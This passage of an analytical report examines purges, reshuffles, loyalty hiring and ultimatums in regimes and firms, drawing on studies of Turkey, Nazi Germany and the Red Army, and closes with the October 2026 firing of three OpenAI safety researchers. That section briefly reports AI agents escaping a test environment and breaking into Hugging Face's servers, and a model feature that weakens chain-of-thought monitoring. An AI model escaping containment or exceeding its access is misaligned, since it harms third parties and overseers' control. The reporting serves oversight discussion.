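A failed coup can also give a leader the opportunity to purge, as Sudduth argued in an earlier dissertation under the name Koga, *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* (2013). The failure discourages another attempt soon. It also reveals who the plotters were, which no loyalty test does reliably, and gives the leader a public reason to act against them.

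Easton and Siverson (2018), in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état*, found that authoritarian leaders who survived a coup attempt tended to rule longer if they purged more harshly, whereas democratic leaders gained nothing from purging.

Leaders also change whom they promote. Timoneda and colleagues' *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize* separates the components of a measure of a dictator's personal control over the regime. After a failed coup, military purges and the appointment of officers for loyalty both increased. In one dataset, the coefficient is 0.235 for loyalty appointments and 0.160 for purges, but the two are not directly comparable because the loyalty item has three levels and the purge item is yes or no. Relative to each item's range, purges increased at least as much. It is safer to conclude that the two go together, with the leader removing some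 officers and replacing them with people he trusts.

These findings don't prove that purging keeps leaders in power. A ruler who has easily crushed a coup can risk a harsh purge, and would probably have lasted a long time without one. The samples also leave out leaders whose rivals overthrew them before they could purge anyone, which makes purging look safer than it is.

Timoneda and colleagues found that leaders' personal control rose after failed coups but showed no clear rise before them, so the coups do not seem to have been a response to a power grab already under way. Control fell at first after failed assassination attempts, which would have made an equally good pretext. These findings rule out some alternative explanations and support the view that a failed coup gives the leader a real advantage, but they do not isolate the effect of the purge itself.

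### Whom leaders remove

Leaders often start by purging the people who helped them into power. *To Purge or Not to Purge?* (Goldring and Matthews, 2021) covers 572 members of 16 ruling bodies between 1922 and 2020, including the Soviet Politburo and Nazi Germany's cabinet. Leaders purged 31.7% of the members who were present at the regime's founding and 10.5% of those who joined later.

Founding members bargained for their posts when the leader still needed them, while later arrivals owe their positions to the leader. Founders also hired their own subordinates, who depend on them, and know from experience which colleagues they can trust in a conspiracy. Half of the purged founding members went to prison, compared with 18% of the other purged members. This fits the idea that leaders feared the founders' connections, because it is hard to organize anything from prison.

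In a second study, *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, Goldring and Matthews (2023) looked at 289 members of 32 ruling bodies that had come to power through a coup. They separated military and security personnel from civilians, and the main plotters from everyone else.

| | Members | Purged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military or security, main plotter | 82 | 14 | 17% |
| Military or security, other | 114 | 4 | 4% |
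| Civilian, main plotter | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| Civilian, other | 84 | 12 | 14% |

Rulers who had taken power by force mostly kept the soldiers they needed, except those who had already shown they would overthrow a government. Civilians were easier to do without. The numbers are small, and Goldring and Matthews describe the result as an association. They had expected civilian plotters to be purged most often. The data did not support this, but nine people are too few to settle the question.

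A company's closest equivalent to a founding member is a co-founder or early research lead who recruited much of a team and has their own reputation. This person may have put the chief executive in office and could help remove them. A leader would have more reason to worry about this person than about a junior employee who complains more loudly.

### Removing the first follower

Removing one person can have a large effect on collective resistance. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why in 1978 with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be protesting before that person joins, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts protesting alone, the person with threshold 1 joins, and so on until all 100 are protesting.

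If the person with threshold 1 is missing, the first protester still acts, but everybody else needs to see at least two people protesting, so nobody follows. An observer would probably think this crowd was far more contented than the other, though 99 of its members are the same people with the same opinions. Removing the person with threshold 60 instead would have left 60 protesters.

The most useful person to remove in this example is the first follower, who may never have complained. A leader can't easily find that person, because loyalty questions and message searches are better at identifying people with strong opinions. Real groups are also harder to disrupt than Granovetter's crowd, because several people usually have similar thresholds and one can take another's place. A leader therefore has to remove more people to be fairly sure of stopping a protest.

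Each dismissal can also anger the remaining staff. If dismissing the person with threshold 1 lowers everyone else's threshold by one, the person whose threshold was 2 now needs only one protester and joins, and the chain continues until all 99 are protesting. Similarly, dismissing the ten people with thresholds 1 to 10 fails to stop the protest from spreading if it lowers everyone else's threshold by ten. Fear has the opposite effect, because it raises thresholds. If the dismissals frighten the first protester into waiting for someone else to protest first, nobody acts.

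Dismissals can frighten the remaining staff into silence or anger them into protest, depending largely on whether they think keeping quiet will protect them. Suppose an employee values their job at 100 and protesting at 20, because the protest might succeed or because their conscience demands it. They have a 50% chance of losing the job if they protest and a 5% chance if they keep quiet. Keeping quiet is then worth 95 and protesting is worth 50 + 20 = 70, so they keep quiet. After a run of dismissals that includes people who never complained, they may put the risk of keeping quiet at 40%. That lowers the value of keeping quiet to 60, which is less than the 70 from protesting, so they protest.

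If the employee could find nearly as good a job elsewhere, so that keeping this one was worth only 20 more than leaving, staying quiet would be worth 19 and protesting 30, even with the original risks. Dismissals should therefore frighten AI researchers less than civil servants in a country with one large employer. The effect also depends on why staff think a colleague was dismissed. If they accept that the colleague stole documents, they have no reason to feel threatened, but if they think the accusation was a pretext, they may expect to be next.

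*Reshuffles or Dismissals?* (Baturo and Olar, 2026) argues that regular dismissals can endanger a dictator because they remove the remaining officials' uncertainty about their own future, and those who are sure they will lose their posts have little reason to wait. In July 2023, Niger's president, Mohamed Bazoum, decided at a cabinet meeting to dismiss the head of the presidential guard, who overthrew him two days later. In Angola, President Agostinho Neto dismissed his interior minister, Nito Alves, in 1976 but left him in the party's upper ranks for months. Alves used the time to organize a coup with others who expected the same treatment, and it failed only because Cuban troops intervened.

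### Purging many people at once

A mass purge partly solves the problem of identifying the right targets, since it can remove hundreds or thousands of people on thin evidence about each. Montagnes and Wolton's *Mass Purges* (2019) models it as a way for a ruler both to make subordinates work harder and to replace those who don't share his aims. The ruler can't see anyone's beliefs, so he has to judge people by the results of their work.

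These two purposes conflict, as a simplified example with hypothetical numbers shows. An organization has 700 supporters of the leader and 300 opponents, each with one project. The leader dismisses everyone whose project fails and hires replacements, 70% of whom are supporters. When people have little to fear, 80% of supporters succeed, but only 40% of opponents do, because they put in little effort. A more frightening punishment makes both groups work harder, and the success rates rise to 90% for supporters and 75% for opponents.

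| | Little fear | More fear |
|---|---|---|
| Successful projects | 680 | 855 |
| People dismissed | 320 | 145 |
| Opponents among those dismissed | 56% | 52% |
| Supporters on the staff afterwards | 78% | 73% |

Fear leads subordinates to finish more projects. But opponents also start to behave like supporters, so the leader is less able to tell them apart by their results, and more opponents survive the purge. Montagnes and Wolton find more generally that harsher violence always raises performance but improves the choice of subordinates only if violence was low to begin with. The share of people purged does not rise steadily with the violence. People can tell who is at risk in a mild purge, but in a violent one even the best record does not guarantee safety.

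In an earlier version of the model, *Mass Purges* (2016), the purge also makes each party member's effort depend on how active all the others are, even though members work on separate projects and may never meet. A company that ranks its staff and dismisses the bottom tenth links its employees in a similar way, since keeping a job depends on doing better than colleagues.

Good behavior under threat of a purge can mislead a leader. Wolton, Wang and Lützenrath, in *Can Mass Purges Root out Corruption?*, study a ruler who can detect theft so easily that nobody steals during the purge. The purge then always increases the share of corrupt officials, plausibly because those who hope to steal later have more to gain from keeping their posts and so take more care to survive. Employees who intend to leak or refuse orders at a decisive moment would have the same reason to behave well until then.

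Purges also do harm when the surviving staff become so cautious that their work suffers. *The accountability dilemma in mass purges* (2026) illustrates this with anti-corruption campaigns in China and Vietnam.

### Turkey after July 2016

On the night of July 15, 2016, part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The plotters bombed parliament, and about 250 people died resisting them. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States, whose movement had for decades encouraged its members to take jobs in the police, courts and schools. Gülen denied ordering the coup.

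The council that oversees judges suspended 2,745 judges and prosecutors the next day. On July 20 the government declared a state of emergency, which lasted two years and let the cabinet issue decrees with the force of law. The first, Decree 667, allowed the state to dismiss public employees it considered to belong to, or have any "connection or contact" with, a terrorist organization or a group that the National Security Council had named as a threat. Later decrees dismissed people directly by listing their names. A single decree in September 2016 removed about 50,000. Those dismissed had no hearing beforehand, lost their passports and could not return to public service.

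In all, the decrees dismissed about 125,000 people, between 3% and 4% of Turkey's public employees. The Constitutional Court ruled in October 2016 that it could not review emergency decrees. In January 2017, under pressure from the Council of Europe, the government set up a commission to hear complaints. The commission received about 127,000 applications and by early 2023 had accepted about 18,000, or 14%. It worked from written files, without hearing applicants in person.

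The Turkish government had a strong case for removing some people quickly. Armed officers had just tried to seize power, and nobody knew how many sympathizers they had in the police and courts that would have to investigate them. But the vague standard of "connection or contact" went much further than this case justified. The evidence officials used included an account at a bank linked to the movement, membership in one of its trade unions, or use of the messaging app ByLock. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a teacher convicted largely for using ByLock, finding that Turkish courts had treated use of the app as near-automatic proof of membership in a terrorist organization.

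The dismissals also reached people with no apparent link to the coup. In September 2016 the education ministry suspended more than 11,000 teachers over alleged support for Kurdish militants, though it later reinstated many of them. The decrees removed several hundred academics who had signed a January petition against military operations in Kurdish towns. These cases fit the idea that a failed coup is an opportunity. So does Erdoğan's remark the morning after that the attempt was "a gift from God" because it would allow him to clean up the army.

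The first suspensions came so quickly that some observers, including the European Union's enlargement commissioner, suspected officials had prepared the lists in advance. They probably had, but this is less damning than it sounds, because the government had been in open conflict with the Gülen movement since 2013 and a security service might well keep a list of suspected members. The coup attempt allowed the government to act on the list without facing a revolt by the people on it.

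Erdoğan kept power and no second coup followed, but one country's experience is not enough to tell whether he needed to dismiss 125,000 people to stay in power. Turkey's public employees also had few good alternatives to their jobs, because private employers were afraid to hire anyone named in a decree. An AI developer could not make other employers afraid to hire the people it dismissed.

### Moving people instead of removing them

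A leader can break up a group of officials by reshuffling them to different posts instead of dismissing them. The officials lose the subordinates and contacts who might have followed them into a revolt, but keep their status and most of their income, so they still have a stake in the leader's survival.

Baturo and Olar compared dismissing and reshuffling ministers, using cabinet lists from 109 autocracies between 1967 and 2020. After they controlled for economic conditions, protests, failed coups and regime type, a leader who dismissed nobody had about a 6.5% chance of losing office in a given year, compared with 23.5% for one who dismissed the whole cabinet. Reshuffles were associated with a lower risk, which fell from 12% with none to 4% with the most. Dismissals were also associated with a higher likelihood of coup attempts, by about 4.5 percentage points.

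These results seem to contradict Easton and Siverson, who looked only at leaders who had just survived a coup attempt and knew who some of their enemies were. In the cabinet data too, the link between dismissals and losing office disappeared after failed coups. Dismissing known plotters may well help a leader, but regularly dismissing ministers mainly makes the remaining ones nervous.

Baturo and Olar's measure of dismissal has a weakness. They could not tell why a minister had left, so they counted ministers who never returned to the cabinet as dismissed and those who returned later as reshuffled. If a leader falls soon after removing a minister, the minister has less time to return, so the removal is more likely to count as a dismissal. This alone could make dismissals look dangerous for leaders. The problem is less serious because the main findings held when they counted every exit as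 a dismissal. They also found that neither dismissals nor reshuffles predicted leaders' deaths from natural causes, which they might have done if some hidden difference between regimes explained the results.

The evidence for the benefits of reshuffling is weaker than the evidence against dismissals. Leaders who lasted more than ten years reshuffled 20% of their cabinets a year on average, only slightly more than the 18% among those who lasted less. The gap in dismissal rates was much larger, at 18% for the longer-lasting leaders and 32% for the others. Reshuffles also had no clear effect on the number of coup attempts, although breaking up conspiracies is supposed to be one of their main advantages.

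Baturo and Olar's main example is Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus, who had eight heads of the KGB, the security police, between 1994 and 2020. Seven went on to other senior posts, including defense minister, ambassador and head of a state company, and one retired. When mass protests broke out after the rigged 2020 election, he moved the officials who had failed to foresee them to new jobs, and almost no senior figure deserted him. Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire reshuffled his cabinet about 60 times. His ministers knew they would not keep any post for long but could get another later if they stayed loyal.

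The political scientist Josef Woldense has studied how Haile Selassie, emperor of Ethiopia until 1974, reshuffled his officials. In December 1960 the commander of the imperial bodyguard and his brother, Germame Neway, seized the capital while the emperor was abroad. The coup collapsed within days, but the emperor could not tell how many other officials had sympathized with it. Woldense argues that reshuffling suits this situation because a ruler can weaken possible enemies without first identifying them.

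Haile Selassie's reign also shows the limits of reshuffling. When Germame's land reforms as a provincial governor annoyed local landowners, the emperor transferred him to another province, but he still went on to plan the coup. In 1974 a committee of mostly junior officers and ordinary soldiers overthrew the emperor. Moving ministers and governors between posts had done little to control them.

Reshuffling is easier for companies than for most governments. Managers often reorganize teams for ordinary reasons, so an employee can rarely prove that a transfer was meant to silence them, and they have no dismissal to challenge in court. A transferred researcher also keeps a salary and unvested shares, which gives them a reason to stay quiet. But highly specialized people are hard to move without wasting their skills, and those with good outside options may treat the transfer as a dismissal and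 leave. A transfer can also spread a critic's complaint to colleagues who had not heard it.

### Ultimatums

A leader who issues an ultimatum announces unwelcome terms and a deadline. Employees then decide whether to stay, so the leader does not have to choose whom to remove.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and within three weeks he had laid off about half of its roughly 7,500 employees and fired several who criticized him in public or on the company's internal chat. On November 16 he emailed the remaining staff that Twitter would need to be "extremely hardcore", with long hours at high intensity. Anyone who wanted to stay had to click "yes" on an online form by 5 p.m. Eastern time the next day. The others would get three months' severance pay.

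More people refused than the company seems to have expected. Press estimates ranged from several hundred to about 1,200, and Twitter closed its offices for several days while it worked out who still had a job. Musk said the company was losing money and needed a smaller, more committed staff. Many of those who left thought the terms were unreasonable or that nobody had told them what they were agreeing to. By April 2023, after further departures and layoffs, Musk said the company had about 1,500 employees.

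An ultimatum of this kind is a poor test of loyalty, because the answer depends heavily on outside options. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 employees, 400 could easily find another job. If 60% of those 400 leave but only 20% of the other 600 do, 640 employees remain, and the share who could easily find another job falls from 40% to 25%. Many of those who clicked "yes" may dislike the leader as much as those who left, but needed the salary or a work visa. By Zakharov's logic, that dependence still works in the leader's favor.

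A shared deadline is also risky for the leader. People who would normally leave one by one must all decide by the same day, in view of one another. At Twitter, employees posted farewell messages and saluting emojis in the company's chat as the deadline approached, which showed undecided colleagues how many people were leaving. If enough people base their decision on how many others are leaving, an ultimatum can set off the mass resignation it was meant to prevent.

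The consequence of not replying also matters. Twitter employees who did nothing lost their jobs. In January 2025 the US Office of Personnel Management sent most federal civilian employees an email with the same subject line that Musk had used, "Fork in the Road". The office wrote that the government wanted staff who were "reliable, loyal, trustworthy", and offered to pay people until September if they resigned. Those who did nothing kept their jobs, at least for the time being. About 75,000 people, roughly 3% of the civilian workforce, accepted the first offer. The share may have been lower than at Twitter because doing nothing was safer, but civil servants also had more job security and fewer employers competing for them.

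An employer that treats silence as resignation can lose an unfair dismissal claim. Gary Rooney, a senior manager at Twitter in Ireland, did not click "yes", and the company told him he had resigned. In 2024 Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission ruled that he had not resigned, found the dismissal unfair and awarded him about €550,000.

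## What loyalty hiring and purges do to performance

The damage that loyalty hiring and purges do to an organization's work is hard to measure because leaders often turn to them when things are already going badly. In those cases, comparing performance before and after a purge would attribute earlier problems to it. Economists have instead looked for situations in which chance decided who had friends in power, or in which employers dismissed people for reasons unrelated to their work. No study has measured the effect at an AI company.

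### Jobs for friends and supporters

*The Costs of Patronage* (Xu, 2018) compares the same British colonial governor's results with and without a personal connection to the minister in London who oversaw him. Governors served six-year terms, but the minister changed about every three years, so a governor could, through no action of his own, get a new superior who was a relative or had gone to the same school. An earlier draft (Xu, 2017) gives the sample as 456 governors in 70 colonies between 1854 and 1966.

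While ministers could appoint whomever they liked, governors with connections in London earned about 10% more, because they got the better-paid colonies. But the same governor, in the same colony, raised 4% less revenue a year when he was connected. This was mainly because he granted more tax exemptions to the settler elite, according to *The costs of public sector patronage*, Xu's summary in Microeconomic Insights. He probably had less to fear from doing the job badly when he had a friend in London. A lack of talent can't explain the fall, since each governor is compared with himself.

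Both gaps disappeared after 1930, when a reform put appointments under an independent board. This supports Xu's explanation, although the Depression disrupted colonial finances at about the same time. The study's main weakness as evidence on loyalty hiring is that shared schools and ancestors are only a rough guide to loyalty.

In *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations* (2020), Colonnelli, Prem and Teso studied public hiring in Brazil by following about two million local election candidates and campaign donors from 1997 to 2014. They compared supporters of parties that narrowly won the mayor's office with supporters of parties that narrowly lost. The two groups should otherwise be alike, because luck plays a large part in a close race. The share with a public job was 22.5% among the losing parties' supporters and 10.5 percentage points higher among the winners'.

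Backing the winner raised the chance of getting a public job most for the least able supporters. The table shows the increase in percentage points.

| Measure of ability | Least able | Most able |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates, jobs requiring a degree (without or with one) | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| Candidates, by earlier private-sector pay (bottom or top third) | 15.4 | 9.5 |
| Donors, by earlier private-sector pay | 6.5 | 5.2 |
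| Candidates, by pay compared with similar workers | 17.5 | 15.2 |
| Donors, by pay compared with similar workers | 10.1 | 7.1 |

Some of these differences are small. For jobs that require a degree, having one still mattered far more than having backed the mayor. The pay measures cover a minority of the sample, because only 27% of candidates and 39% of donors had worked in the private sector before the election. Colonnelli and colleagues did not measure job performance, so their result shows a fall in qualifications, which may or may not have led to worse services.

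The mayors seem to have been rewarding past help more than seeking people who shared their views. Supporters who had only recently changed sides did about as well as those who had backed the party for years. People with poor private-sector prospects may also have wanted the jobs more, which fits Zakharov's argument about outside options.

### When political agreement helps

Most US officials who manage government contracts stay in their jobs when the president changes. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. For more than 15,000 officers, they compared contracts overseen by the same officer in years when the officer's politics matched the president's and in years when they did not.

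Cost overruns were higher by about 1% of the contract's initial value, or 6% of the average overrun, when the officer was on the opposite political side from the president. On a $10 million contract, that is an extra $100,000 on top of an average overrun of roughly $1.7 million. The difference was concentrated in large and uncertain contracts, where an officer's effort probably matters most. It appeared both when Obama replaced Bush and when Trump replaced Obama, so it was not a reaction to one president.

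Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign that managers gave these officers harder contracts or held back their careers. The researchers think the officers were less motivated. In staff surveys, civil servants from groups with more Democrats reported more effort and a stronger sense of mission under Democratic presidents. The survey evidence is indirect because the researchers had to estimate respondents' politics from their sex, minority status and department. Party registration is also a crude measure of whether someone agrees with a policy, and the data exclude the Department of Defense, the government's largest buyer.

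This result and the two patronage studies seem to conflict because they measure different things. A connected governor could expect protection from the minister. The procurement officers had the same job security under every president, and only their agreement with the government changed. Agreement can raise effort, as the ally principle and Gailmard and Patty's model of zealots both predict, while protection can lower it.

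Replacing dissenters with supporters saves money only if little skill is lost. On these figures, replacing a dissenting officer with an equally skilled supporter would save about 1% of a contract's value. If the supporter's inexperience added 2% to the cost, the government would be worse off. The saving would also last only as long as the policy does.

### Scientists and managers dismissed in Nazi Germany

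In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included university professors. Private firms began forcing out Jewish managers that year, although no law yet required it. Most of these dismissals were racial persecution rather than purges in the sense used so far. But they help show the effects of losing skilled people, because they had little to do with how well people worked.

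Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared university science departments that lost many people with those that lost few. Losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely output normally varies), and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of a department's buildings to Allied bombing reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the departments recovered.

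Losing leading scientists did the most damage. The damage may have lasted so long partly because strong departments attract strong recruits, so a department that loses its best people also hires weaker ones later. Comparing departments removes the effect of anything that hit all of German science equally, such as the war, but it can't rule out that departments with many Jewish scientists also suffered in other ways.

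Waldinger also studied the scientists who stayed. *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) found that their productivity did not fall when they lost colleagues in their own department, even outstanding ones, but did fall when they lost a co-author. An earlier version, *Peer effects in science* (2009), estimated that losing a co-author of average quality reduced a scientist's productivity by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. So departments seem to have suffered mainly because they lost the dismissed scientists' own work and did not replace them with anyone as good. The dismissals also made their remaining co-authors less productive, and those co-authors often worked in other departments.

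Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger (2021), in *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance*, collected the names of people in about 30,000 senior posts at 655 companies on the Berlin stock exchange. People of Jewish origin held 15.8% of these posts in 1932 and almost none by 1938. The average affected company had lost 22% of its managers, and its share price fell by about 10% compared with unaffected companies. The gap lasted until at least 1943, when the data end. Dividends fell by about 7.5%, and the return on assets by 4.1 percentage points.

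Huber and colleagues found that companies that lost Jewish managers did about as badly even when the regime favored them, which is evidence against other explanations such as boycotts or official hostility. They also found that share prices fell only where the dismissed managers had made up a large share of the managers with university degrees or of those with links to other firms. Prices did not fall where they had made up a large share of only the experienced managers. General hostility to firms with Jewish managers would not produce that pattern. Wartime controls make German share prices a less reliable guide to value in the last years of the data, but dividends and returns also fell.

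Neither study measures what Germany's rivals gained. The physicist Hans Bethe, for example, lost his post at Tübingen in 1933 and was leading the theoretical division at Los Alamos ten years later.

### Turnover in Brazilian schools

Replacing many staff can do harm even when the people who leave are not exceptional. In Brazil, mayors influence who runs and teaches in municipal schools. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, compared towns where the ruling party narrowly lost the mayor's office with towns where it narrowly kept it. Test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower where a new party took over, a loss roughly a third the size of the gains from some of the most successful education programs, such as smaller classes.

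In a 2018 version of the study, Akhtari and colleagues report that a change of party raised the share of headmasters replaced within a year by 28 percentage points and the share of teachers replaced by 11. Schools in the same towns but outside the mayor's control had no extra turnover and no fall in scores, so a local recession or crime wave does not explain the changes in the mayor's schools. Lower spending does not explain them either, since the new mayors did not spend less on education. It also made no difference whether the winning party was on the left or the right.

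The new headmasters had less experience and the new teachers had less education, but this explained only part of the fall in performance. Staff in the affected schools also reported fewer programs for pupils, less training and less cooperation with one another. Replacing half a team with equally able people would therefore probably still reduce performance somewhat while the newcomers learn to work together.

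The result may depend on the country, so the Brazilian figure can't be assumed to be typical. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the Brazilian estimates almost exactly, then applied the same method in Chile and found no effect on test scores. One possible reason is that Chilean mayors disrupt their schools less.

### Armies

An army may go decades without being tested in war. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argues in *Different Threats, Different Militaries* that regimes at serious risk of a coup avoid the practices that make an army most capable. Her book *The Dictator's Army* (2015) compares how armies chose officers, trained, gave orders and shared information with how they then fought.

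South Vietnam's rulers often promoted officers for loyalty and tightly controlled what commanders could do. Their army was better equipped than North Vietnam's but frequently fought worse. Its 1st Division, stationed far from the capital, was an exception, with competent leadership and a good record in battle. In Iraq, after serious defeats in the 1980s war with Iran, Saddam Hussein allowed parts of his army more realistic training and gave their commanders more freedom. In April 1988 these units recaptured the Faw peninsula in about a day and a half.

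These comparisons show that the same country could field good and bad units at once, or improve an army within a few years, so culture and wealth can't be the whole explanation. But they cover only a few wars, and other things changed at the same time. Iraq, for example, had many more tanks than Iran by 1988, used chemical weapons and was facing an exhausted enemy.

Iraqi Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki divided and politicized the security forces before they collapsed against the Islamic State in 2014. According to Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes Article on Coup Prevention in Iraq*, the political scientist Erica De Bruin thinks his choices undermined the army but were rational for him because a coup endangers a leader personally. Corruption had also left many Iraqi units with far fewer soldiers than their rosters listed, so loyalty appointments were not the only cause of the collapse.

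#### The Red Army purge of 1937–38

Stalin's purge of the Red Army began in earnest in June 1937, when he had Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and seven other senior commanders shot after a secret trial. Three of the five marshals died in the purge, along with most of the army, corps and division commanders. Two years later the Soviet Union attacked Finland, and about five times as many Soviet soldiers died as Finns. In the summer of 1941 Germany destroyed whole Soviet armies within weeks.

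The traditional explanation is that Stalin had killed the people who knew how to fight a modern war. Tukhachevsky had helped develop the theory of deep operations, in which tanks and aircraft break through and attack far behind the front. Survivors had reason to avoid his ideas and to wait for orders.

Historians such as Roger Reese have argued that the purge of the Red Army was smaller than people once thought and that the army's rapid growth was a larger problem. In older accounts, the army lost between a quarter and half of its officers. Figures from Soviet archives suggest that political discharges removed 7.7% of them in 1937 and 3.7% in 1938, and about 30% of those discharged later returned. Meanwhile, the army grew from about 1.5 million soldiers to about 5 million by June 1941, so it would have been desperately short of trained officers even without a purge. Germany also defeated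 France in six weeks in 1940, although the French army had not been purged.

Both sides have a point, because the overall percentage doesn't show that the purge hit the highest ranks hardest. An army can replace a lieutenant in a year or so, but a corps commander takes decades to train. The army's expansion made this worse, since fewer senior officers were left to teach the new ones. This doesn't prove that the purge caused the disasters of 1941. The Red Army had beaten the Japanese at Khalkhin Gol in August 1939, when the killings were still recent, and Stalin refused to prepare for a German attack that his agents had predicted.

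The purge may have contributed to that mistake as well. Filipp Golikov, the head of military intelligence, passed on many warnings in early 1941 but described those that gave a date for the attack as probable disinformation, which was what Stalin believed. Several earlier heads of the service had been arrested and shot. We can't know what Golikov would have written if he had felt safe, or whether Stalin would have listened.

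#### An experiment with generals

In a laboratory experiment published in 2018, the political scientist Andrew Bausch tested how the threat of a coup affects a leader's choice of generals. Historical cases can't show what a leader would have done without that threat. Participants in small groups played a game in which a leader picked a general to fight a war, and everyone in the group benefited from winning. In one version the leader's position was safe, in another the group held elections, and in a third the general could attempt a coup. Leaders who faced coups were more likely to pass over the best general for a loyal one. In a second game, they were more likely to rotate generals, which kept any one of them from gaining much experience.

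The experiment is good evidence that the threat of a coup makes leaders accept a weaker army, because the games differed only in that threat. It is little help in estimating how much weaker real armies become, because Bausch set the generals' chances of winning himself and participants risked a small payment rather than their lives.

### What might decide the loss in AI research

These studies are about governors, chemists and soldiers, so they apply to AI research only by analogy. Most of the figures don't transfer, but the studies suggest where a loss would be large.

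The harm from dismissals depends heavily on how hard the dismissed people are to replace. Suppose the best ten researchers on a team of 100 produce 40% of its results. Dismissing ten people at random would reduce output by 10% on average, while dismissing the best ten would reduce it by 40%. A company's loss would be closer to 40% if its leading researchers were also its most confident critics, which is plausible because they have other job options. Replacements of that quality are also scarce. The German results suggest that such a loss can last for many years, although an AI company that kept its computers and revenue would probably recover faster than a university under the Nazis.

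The loss also depends on how closely researchers work together. Suppose that all 100 are equally productive, that ten leave, and that each had two close collaborators who stay and lose 13% of their output, as Waldinger's physicists did. The total loss is then 12.6% instead of 10%. With five collaborators each, it would be 16.5%. Training a large model takes many people working on one system, so the figure for co-authors is probably a better guide than the finding that losing department colleagues made no difference. But companies keep shared code and records of experiments, which a physicist's co-author in 1933 did not have, so a departure should do less damage.

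Computing power weakens the comparison further. Waldinger found that people mattered more than buildings, but he studied a period when a chemist could do good work with modest equipment. A modern AI company with fewer good researchers but far more computing power than its rivals might still be ahead. Losing skilled researchers would also matter less if AI systems could do their work.

Rival AI developers release new models every few months and customers can compare them, so a leader who replaced good engineers with loyal ones might see the damage within a year, much sooner than Stalin did. But customers mostly compare how useful the models are. If a company removed the people who search for dangerous behavior in its models, or who check its security, its products might look just as good until something went wrong, and might even reach the market sooner.

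Political agreement could also help a leader, because researchers who believe in a project may put in more effort than equally skilled colleagues who have come to dislike it. Letting unhappy people move to other work might help both sides. The procurement study suggests a modest gain, at least for people whose jobs do not change. Spenkuch and colleagues leave open whether disagreement matters more in companies, where reassigning staff and leaving are both easier. None of these studies measures the value of an employee who notices a mistake and is willing to tell the boss.

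## Dismissals, reorganizations and dissent at AI companies

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni studied whether people can still check what the company's models are doing. Jasmine Wang helped lead its work on safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, while the employees say they were doing their jobs.

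### The OpenAI firings of October 2026

OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers to get information for a task. It brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which published a detailed report on the incident in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

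Korbak was METR's technical contact during that investigation. He wrote on X that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. As Forlini reported, Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason only orally. The reason was how he had communicated with METR, which he says was his job.

Wang says OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 8 letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that she had been given this access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT did not, and she could not log out herself. The executive's emails appeared in the same inbox as her own. She clicked on a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again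 to remove her access.

Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. Much of today's monitoring depends on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, so a model that reasons less readably is harder to check. According to the letter, he coordinated this work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

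The three also denied several rumors. They wrote that they were not the source of a September 1 article in The Information about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. They said they did not know who the source was and had no reason to leak the information, because the article undermined their own work on industry-wide limits. They also said OpenAI had never raised with them an allegation about sharing a board-level memo.

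OpenAI replied on October 9 that a thorough investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, CBS News reported. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not describe the information or link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. That is hard to reconcile with Korbak's account of his meeting, although a company might well give an employee a more specific reason than it gives the press.

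More details came out on October 22. OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). Some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. OpenAI regarded Signal as an unapproved channel but said its use was not the only reason for the firings.

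A week later, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, why that was grounds for firing, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by November 13 and a promise not to fire people who share safety information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also brought up a warning two employees had given executives months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives defended the quick pace of testing by pointing to the release schedule. If this is accurate, it gives executives a motive to want fewer warnings, but it is not evidence that they fired anyone for giving one.

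Whistleblower law would probably not protect the three even if their account is right. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), pointed out that California's protection covers disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private groups.

### What would settle the dispute

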